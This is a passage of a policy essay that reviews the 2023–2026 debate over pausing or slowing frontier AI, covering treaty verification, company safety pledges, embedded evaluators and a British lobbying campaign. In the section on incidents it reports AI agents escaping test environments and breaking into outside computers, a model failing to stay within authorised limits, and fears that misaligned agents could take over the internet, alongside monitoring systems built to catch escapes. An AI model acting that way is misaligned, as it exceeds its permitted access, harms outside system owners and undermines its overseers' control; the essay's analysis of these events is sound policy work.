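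Countries also have options between stopping alone and signing a treaty. *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI* distinguishes a long moratorium, which would take unprecedented international cooperation, from slowing AI, which a country can do through its own regulations and economic policy. A country that only slows down loses its lead more gradually but also gains less time.

### How long an agreement would take

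In mid-2026 Grace wrote *AI pause the case for ASAP* for people who favour a pause at some point but not yet. Some of them want the most advanced models possible for safety research during the pause. Others think the world has only a limited willingness to pause and should save it for when it matters. Like Elmore in 2023, Grace replied that a pause would take time to arrange. She thought a first pause would make a second one much easier, partly because many people's only objection is that a pause is impossible. She also argued that it will be very late to begin by the time everyone is confident that the models are dangerous.

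Her readers disagreed about whether practice helps. One cited the Covid pandemic as a counterexample, since measures that most people had accepted in principle became unpopular after governments used them. Another replied that hardly anyone outside the industry would notice a pause in AI research, whereas lockdowns affected everybody. A third thought an early pause was as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to increase it, especially if China caught up in the meantime or the pause did little to reduce any immediate risk.

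One commenter said that supporters of an international agreement would first have to win over politicians and the public, and then work out details such as how to track chips. Governments would then negotiate, fail and try again, and might eventually agree to a pause starting two years later. Campaigners had spent several years on the first two steps and still had a long way to go.

That timetable looks slow compared with the forecasts of November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that many people had shortened their timelines after METR published evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo now expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thought people had changed their minds too much, and told readers to also prepare for a world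 that still looked mostly normal in 2029.

If Christiano is right, a treaty that takes three years will come too late, but a domestic order might not. A commenter on Grace's post thought the American government could get about 80% of the way to a pause just by telling the big companies to stop. It could then work out monitoring with China and threaten to restart if China refused to negotiate. A coordinated pause might therefore have to begin as a unilateral one. People who reject unilateral pauses because they can last only as long as the pausing side's lead might accept a short one that allows time for talks, though they would have to find the threat to restart credible.

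### What inspectors would look for

Proposals for checking compliance focus on chips because chips are easier to find than ideas. Large training runs need many specialised processors, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use a lot of electricity. MIRI's draft would have countries monitor chip production, gather their chips into declared facilities and admit inspectors to suspicious sites. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips produced with the number they found, and check what the chips were being used for.

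How hard a pause would be to enforce depends heavily on where the limit on training computation is set. A single AI chip of a type common in 2023 can sustain roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training, so it would take about 79 years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand such chips would take a month, and a hundred would take just under ten months. Inspectors would easily notice a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, but a hundred would fit in a modest server room. A low limit leaves more margin for error about what is dangerous, but it requires inspectors to track much smaller groups of chips.

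The limit would also have to fall over time. Barnett noted in 2023 that 10²⁴ operations cost only about $1 million, and that by one estimate this might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware might offset the increase in a decade. Barnett also cited an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. If both trends continued during a ban, they would offset a tenfold price increase in about two years.

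So a long pause would have to restrict research too, as MIRI's draft does, and inspectors would have much less to count when checking research. Barnett thought most progress in algorithms came from small experiments and published ideas. A ban on using AI to improve AI would have the same problem, and it gained prominent support in 2026. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Shapira gives listeners links to Ezra Klein's September New York Times column calling for such a ban and to an essay by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, on what the ban would mean in practice.

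### How much power the state would need

Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government with the powers of a police state, though he said he was uncertain. He compared AI with tax havens, which survive even though most governments would like to close them, because any country gains by becoming one. He expected the gains from breaking an AI ban to be far larger. He also argued that stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing what people now regard as free speech. He accepted that a police state would be better if catastrophe were clearly imminent, but thought the evidence for that was too weak.

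Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts replied that the world was more likely to muddle along than to end up in a dystopia. Two of Barnett's own examples, human cloning and nuclear power, give Heninger some support. Both are also on Grace's 2022 list, and governments have restrained them for decades without a global police force. But Barnett thinks AI could make one country richer than all the others combined, and nobody expected that of cloning. The comparison with tax havens also has a weakness, because a country does not risk destroying itself by becoming a tax haven, as it might by developing AI.

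The objection is much weaker against a short pause, or against a pause in one country, where officials would only have to watch a few large companies. Even then, some people do not want to give governments the power. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes two opponents of a pause, known online as janus and antra, who object that it would strengthen governments and committees. The essay replies that a committee with a serious task can do good work, and that companies in a race have little time for anything except making models more capable. A reader of Grace's essay worried more specifically that a real pause might include an exception giving America's National Security Agency the most advanced models.

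In June 2026 the American government used export controls to block Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, which gave both sides an example to cite. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira welcomed the block because nobody could now claim that a government was unable to stop a model. He also said the government had acted "like a clown show", from bad motives and without a plan for China. His host Prakash Narayanan agreed that the state had always had this power, but called the episode "a little bit of a small tyranny" and said that such unpredictable and apparently vengeful regulation would make technology companies distrust the government. The block is good evidence that the American government can act quickly against an American company, but not that it could run an inspection system fairly for years or get another country to accept one.

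### Stored-up progress and hidden work

Belrose's other objections concern what happens during a pause. One, which Karnofsky shared, is that chips and ideas would accumulate and make progress extremely fast once the pause ended. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate during a three-year pause, the same chips could do 27 times as much work by the end of it. A jump that large would give people little chance to study the models in between.

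A coordinated pause can reduce this danger by limiting chip production and research as well as training, and by raising the limit in steps at the end. Chips and ideas will keep accumulating in other countries during a unilateral pause, so it cannot reduce the danger.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, predicts nearly the opposite of a jump. In this account, AI advances quickly because investors keep spending more, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would probably end the boom, leaving only the slow improvement of hardware, and restarting would be hard. The two predictions can't both hold in full. If investors leave, companies will not stockpile many chips, and if companies do stockpile chips, restarting will be easy. Someone who wants a pause in order to gain time might even see a slow restart as an advantage.

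Belrose also expected a pause to drive work underground. This could mean secret data centres, but companies can also keep working on models they are not allowed to release. Commenters on Grace's essay raised this after the block on Fable. One thought that stopping releases without stopping development was in many ways "worse than useless". Another thought it was roughly neutral, because it slightly weakens the incentive to develop new models but makes it much harder for outsiders to scrutinise the models companies use internally.

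Some of this secrecy exists without a pause. The publisher's note to Littlejohn's December 2026 essay *Society Is Not Software* quotes Axios as reporting that many employees no longer thought their companies' unreleased models could safely be released. Unlike rules that covered only sales, a treaty that covered training would at least give inspectors a reason to look at such models.

### Safety research during a pause

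In 2023 Belrose warned that a pause would limit researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Companies have since trained far stronger models, so a pause beginning now would give researchers much better material than the one she was arguing against. One of Grace's readers thought there was still a great deal to learn from existing models. The argument has also lost some force because people can keep using it to justify waiting for a better model, until waiting for the next one is too dangerous.

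It is still a real loss for people such as Jan Leike, who hope to hand alignment research over to AI and for whom a slightly better model could be worth many researchers. Mowshowitz mentioned in November that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, had underperformed on safety research tasks. If that is typical, stronger models will help safety research less than their general ability suggests, which weakens the case for waiting. But one model's results can't settle this.

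An opponent of any pause predicted that the restrictions of mid-2026 would produce nothing of value for safety. Even if that is true, it would be a poor test of whether a pause can help safety, because those restrictions mainly affected releases and nobody had planned a research programme to use the time. The drawbacks also depend on the type of pause. In a unilateral pause, safety researchers may end up studying weaker models than those foreign rivals are building, whereas in a coordinated pause they still have the strongest models in the world to study.

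### Whether a pause would ever end

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, published on 10 November 2026, Grace wrote that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than making sure not to stop it too much. She thought that worrying about over-regulation and about getting every rule exactly right had become a mark of sophistication. In her view, the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She argued that badly designed rules do not change this comparison much, because their usual side effect is to slow things down, which is the same small harm.

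She also thought a halt was unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She found the opposite view so strange that she wondered if she was missing something, and compared it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. She suspected that those who worry about a permanent stop trust their own generation, but not later ones, to make decisions, and would sacrifice a great deal to keep the choice for themselves. Her third point was that involving the public is not very dangerous, though some people act as if the public should never be roused.

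Barnett disagrees with both of her main claims. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause, by which he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He did not think governments would necessarily plan this. Germany, for example, suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Some moratoriums have ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But Barnett saw no way to prove that an AI was safe if the main fear was that it might hide its intentions. He thought that governments would keep extending the pause by default if the law demanded proof, and that fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards would make them more reluctant to lift it.

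He also argues that societies usually regulate new technology too much. He found it hard to name a technology that governments regulate too little, though one reader suggested synthetic biology and research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expected strong regulation of AI even without the safety community's help, so he thought more campaigning would probably push regulation too far. Brad Littlejohn, a conservative policy adviser, by contrast follows Edmund Burke in arguing that the burden of proof should fall on innovators, because it is easier to break things than to repair them.

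Barnett thinks delay would deprive people of large benefits, because AI could make them many times richer and help cure ageing and disease. He gives substantial weight to people alive today. He rejects the argument that, because so many people might live in the future, any small reduction in extinction risk outweighs these benefits. He would not accept an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk to cure ageing, but he thinks the real trade-off is much more favourable than that. He has since co-founded Mechanize, so he now has a financial interest in whether AI is delayed.

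About 60 million people die each year. On the assumption most generous to Barnett's side, that AI would prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year pause would lead to roughly 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of the eight billion people alive. If only people alive today count, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Someone who accepts the summit survey's median risk of 25% would need the pause to remove about a third of that risk. Someone who gives future generations much weight would accept a far smaller reduction. Grace's claim that over-regulation does very little harm is therefore easy to defend for people who think the risk is high or who care greatly about the distant future, but hard for those who, like Barnett, think alignment is fairly easy.

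A permanent stop would have greater downsides. wolajacy says that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also worried about never building it, partly because advanced AI could help humanity survive other dangers. A reply in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, similar to Grace's, is that humanity would have a thousand years to correct too much caution but no chance to correct a fatal mistake.

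Barnett's two fears also weaken each other. If a ban needs a world police state to survive, an ordinary treaty will fail long before it becomes permanent. The permanent ban he fears would require governments competent enough to enforce it for generations but too rigid to notice when it is no longer needed. That is possible, but less likely than a pause that collapses or one that lasts somewhat too long. It would be less likely still if the agreement set conditions for ending the pause. One reader of Grace's earlier essay, who supported a pause, thought governments would not consider one without a framework for lifting or extending it.

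### Where governments stood in late 2026

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned a further exchange by November. An incident channel could help build the trust needed for verification, but agreeing to talk does not commit either country to letting foreign inspectors count its chips.

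Trump showed little interest in going further. The Associated Press reported that in the same week he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Littlejohn describes an unnamed senior government adviser who accepted that some regulation would be necessary but wanted to legislate against each harm only after it appeared. A government with that outlook might respond to a disaster but would be unlikely to start building an inspection system in advance.

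The companies had moved further towards a slowdown than the White House had. A protest organiser who commented on Grace's essay said that by the summer Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other companies verifiably did the same. In early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another essay calling for legislation to help slow the race. Only governments can provide the verification Anthropic wanted across borders.

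## What influence inside the companies has achieved

No American law requires a frontier AI company to slow down, so most delays so far have been the companies' own decisions. People who favour working with the companies hoped that safety-minded staff and leaders would bring about such decisions. By late 2026 there was a long public record of what the companies had promised and done, but it is much harder to say what they would have done without those staff and leaders.

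### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Few safety researchers have been better placed to influence an AI company. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board, and the company had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. When Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left in October, the company disbanded his team too.

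This is the best example for people who advise against these jobs. If a co-founder on the board could not secure the promised computing power, a new employee has little hope of redirecting the company. But the promise had no schedule, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company was keeping it, so its failure is weaker evidence about commitments that outsiders can check.

Kokotajlo helped end OpenAI's use of agreements not to criticise the company by refusing to sign one, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. The link between cause and effect is unusually clear, because OpenAI gave up the agreements, and released former employees from theirs, soon after journalists reported on them. Supporters of working at AI companies can cite the episode because only an employee could have refused to sign. Critics can reply that the refusal worked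 because he was leaving and the press took an interest.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its best-known commitment without any such exodus. Under its first RSP, it would stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it had such a lead, the policy still called for delay until Anthropic could make a strong argument that the danger was contained, or until the lead was gone. Version 3 relies more on disclosure, through published risk reports on Anthropic's models and a public list of safety goals.

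Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that governments had acted slowly, that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

The argument about rivals was just as available in 2023, when METR included an exception for dangerous competitors in its original proposal. But by 2026 the models were much closer to the thresholds, and keeping the pledge would have cost more. Evan Hubinger was right that companies more readily promise to give up future profits than current ones, but Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it had to give up those profits.

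Anthropic gave the race with its rivals as its reason for rewriting its safety pledge, and Max Tegmark blamed the companies for that race. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His criticism is fair to most of the industry but less fair to Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, although that law never required anyone to stop developing AI.

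People who defended the change said that an RSP could give governments something to copy without being an ironclad promise. Earlier versions had also affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger filters against help with weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for those safeguards. The policy therefore led Anthropic to add safeguards to a model it wanted to sell, which is much cheaper than not building one.

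### Pauses after the accidents

Between April and September 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got out of their test environments and reached outside computer systems, breaking into some of them. Both companies then slowed part of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

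Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Fortune (2026) described new monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test. Outside experts welcomed the changes, though some wanted more, and Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping.

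After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI halted the training run involved. It said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

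Giving up a planned release of its best model was probably OpenAI's biggest sacrifice on this list. Somebody at the company had to design those tests, and its leaders had to act on the results. But a company also has commercial reasons not to sell an agent that goes beyond its instructions, particularly just after its agents have broken into someone else's computers.

### Pressure from staff and Amodei's plan

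Employees had been publicly pressing for slower AI development. In July some published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and by the start of September the companies had adopted "pacing" as a milder word than "pausing". The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay that linked to the letter and echoed its title. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that was just as misaligned could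 take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
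3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

He said that pacing did not mean halting training. He still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Campaigners had said much the same about the value of time, though they would add that the campaign had to start years before the models were worth studying.

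OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thought nobody should trust Amodei with so much power, even if his concern was genuine.

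On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It gave government backing to something like the first of Amodei's three steps but did not include the other two.

### How much the evaluators could see

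Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a London evaluation group, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the summer's worst incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on how a company monitors the models it uses internally, which nobody can learn from the finished model.

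Anthropic gave outside evaluators access fairly quickly. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

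These terms were better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Other evaluators get less, and those on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

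Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, not METR. Accenture is a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic chose the firm itself and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, will pay for its work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while doing other significant business with the same company. Anthropic seemed to agree in principle. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's earlier proposal for legislation would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a rating and assignment system to stop them from shopping around for a lenient one.

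METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments, though they have given it access to their models.

Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

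Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily, and he thought the evaluators were well chosen. But he did not think the agreements amounted to employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he feared the company was retreating from that pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers understand their models, looked a lot like contract work.

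METR had already used deep access to Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This was unwelcome news from a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, and outsiders could not have established it alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

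Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He added that the study was separate from the promise of embedded evaluators and had begun well before it.

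The study may have influenced how Anthropic applied its policy. One threshold in the policy concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold already. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed.

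On 10 November Anthropic told American financial regulators that it met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work mattered, but Anthropic had already warned in its previous filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It was also about to sell shares, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can face legal penalties.

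### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced its most deliberate slowdown so far. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training a new model, the company would not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that over 100 people had moved from capabilities teams to alignment and security, and Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

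Anthropic still had a lead and used some of it for safety, which is roughly what version 3 of its policy called for. But the delay is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year of work produces what would once have taken about 99 weeks, a gain of 47 weeks. Even a complete stop of six weeks would offset only about 11 of those 47, and Anthropic did not stop completely.

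The 14-day wait is even weaker. METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, capabilities researchers would still have the newest model for about four weeks before the next one arrived, and could use its predecessor during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That is longer than the gap between models, so these researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation old.

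Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raised a different problem, which is that Anthropic's own word is the only evidence of a delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Research on alignment and security is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as such research. Its products had still arrived on time, including two new models ten days before the share sale. The blogger did believe that Anthropic had delayed something, because its October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. METR's team inside Anthropic could check such dates in future, which would answer part of this complaint.

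In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also set out five elements of a law: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and powers to hold back models whose safeguards do not match their abilities. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes safety experts who said the plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban instead, and had proposed one with Senator Bernie Sanders.

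### Whether insiders or accidents caused the restraint

One reading of this record is that safety-minded leaders and staff made restraint possible. They wrote the tests and policies, and many of the evaluators who moved into the companies had previously worked at one of them. Some of their achievements came before the summer's accidents. METR has tested models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic since March 2023, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI began giving METR access to their most capable internal models in February 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months.

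Anthropic was also talking about slowing down before the public knew of any break-in. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in early June that the company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. In an essay that month, Amodei called the evidence of AI's risks undeniable and cited what Mythos could do to computer security. But The Next Web reported that Anthropic also filed for a share sale on 1 June, and on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, which led every major benchmark.

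The companies' restraint may instead have come only after accidents and outside pressure. The dates support this for training, but not for releases. Both companies had withheld models or limited access to them before July 2026, but neither is known to have paused training for safety until its agents had broken into other people's systems. Amodei cites one of those break-ins as a reason for changing his mind. In February, without such a shock, Anthropic had instead dropped its pledge.

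OpenAI lost many of its leading safety researchers in 2024, and much of the community distrusted its chief executive. Yet after the accidents it announced a broader pause than Anthropic's and gave up a flagship release. If safety-minded leadership were the main cause of restraint, Anthropic would be expected to have done more. However, OpenAI had also had the most serious accident, so it had more to put right, and it was partly copying Anthropic when it agreed to admit evaluators.

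The simplest account that fits the dates is that the companies slowed training because of the accidents, and insiders influenced how they used the time. That would explain why the response included teams of evaluators and security criteria as well as an apology. But this is an inference from the order of events, which would look much the same if the companies had mainly wanted to reassure customers, regulators and investors. By late September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was investigating the industry, and Anthropic was preparing its share sale.

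### The missing comparison

Amodei's central claim is that Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic. From 2023 to early 2026, the companies had safety-minded insiders but no serious accident of this kind. They published policies, gave some testers access and kept scaling. In the summer of 2026 they had both insiders and accidents, and they paused. No frontier company without safety staff has had a comparable accident, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether such a company would have paused too.

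Any comparison with what would have happened otherwise also has to count the harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it really hurts the company in the short term. But Amodei admits that a company that stays ahead to set an example also speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz thinks the example is still far too weak to justify that. If Remmelt Ellen is even partly right that Anthropic's founders brought systems like ChatGPT forward by a few years, six weeks in late 2026 would make up for very little of that time. Anthropic would have to make up the rest through better safety methods or by changing what other companies do.

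Amodei offers some evidence that Anthropic's practices influence other AI companies. He says that many recruits join because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost every time, he says, those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think will get them hired, which would exaggerate the effect. The other companies know what rejected offers led them to change, so their account would be better evidence than Amodei's.

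Dated internal records would help most in judging how much the accidents mattered. If safety staff had proposed pausing training before July and their leaders had refused, then the accidents were decisive, and the insiders' contribution was to have a plan ready. If leaders had already agreed to pause, the accidents mattered much less. Embedded evaluators could find this out by interviewing staff, although Apollo could publish what it heard at OpenAI only if the company or other evidence confirmed it.

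The companies' later behaviour could also help show what inside influence has achieved. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait while it was ahead. The evidence would be stronger if it kept the rule after a rival overtook it and evaluators confirmed this, or if OpenAI or Google adopted a similar rule without another accident to prompt them.

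## Whether public campaigning helps or backfires

People in AI safety have long warned one another that politicians would stop listening if anyone mentioned human extinction. ControlAI's work in Britain is probably the best-documented test of that warning, because its staff talked directly to lawmakers about extinction and counted how many would support them publicly.

### ControlAI's approach to British lawmakers

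Gabriel Alfour, who in 2023 had accused people of lying when they asked for less than they wanted, designed the campaign. ControlAI first ran shorter campaigns on Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people), but could not tell how much difference they made. In December 2024 it started emailing members of the British parliament, where it had no contacts. Staff briefed those who replied and asked them to sign a statement.

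The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It mentions the risk of extinction only when noting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called it a global priority. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but does not ask for a pause or a ban.

In February 2026 Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 now supported the campaign. The House of Lords had held two debates that January, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour concluded that policy experts had been wrong to tell him these subjects were too far outside the Overton window. He found that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence, but that persuading them was the easiest step because they already wanted everyone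 to stay alive.

He also argued that the AI safety community had spent a decade finding respectable reasons not to tell people about the danger. Because he gave evaluations, company safety teams and discreet think tanks as examples, his post started an argument about much more than ControlAI.

### What the signatures were worth

One critic found that only about 35 of the 112 names belonged to members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about chatbots that encourage self-harm or pose as therapists. The critic suspected that about this many MPs dislike AI in general and will readily sign something critical of it.

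The critic also looked up five of the MPs at random and found that only one, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on topics such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. Lake's speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, an evaluation group of the kind Alfour dismissed.

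Alfour replied that he had not been writing an impact report. He said the briefings, signatures and debates proved that experts were wrong to say politicians could not hear about extinction. The critic admitted forgetting the debates, but said that the House of Lords has little power and discusses five to ten subjects every working day. The critic also thought that because Alfour had accused evaluators and quieter policy groups of avoiding the truth, he needed to show that his own method worked better. Alfour answered that people who believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy should state that belief plainly, whether or not doing so works.

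Alfour is right about the narrow point, because even a lawmaker who signs the statement and then does nothing has listened to a briefing on extinction without ending the conversation. But signing meant supporting only regulation that the government had already promised, so it is a much easier test of the Overton window than a demand for a ban would have been.

Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour said he wanted lawmakers to take a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. Outsiders can therefore judge the campaign fairly by checking whether the harder actions followed.

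Oliver Habryka said that ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes had exaggerated the harm and picked its statistics selectively, and he guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied misleading anyone. He said that the campaign's web page was for the general public and that a longer report contained the arguments, and he asked Habryka which claims went too far. Habryka had not given a detailed case, so the accusation remains unproven. The accusation matters because ControlAI sets itself apart from other groups mainly by claiming to say what it really wants. Alfour now lists the deepfake campaign among the methods ControlAI gave up.

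### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

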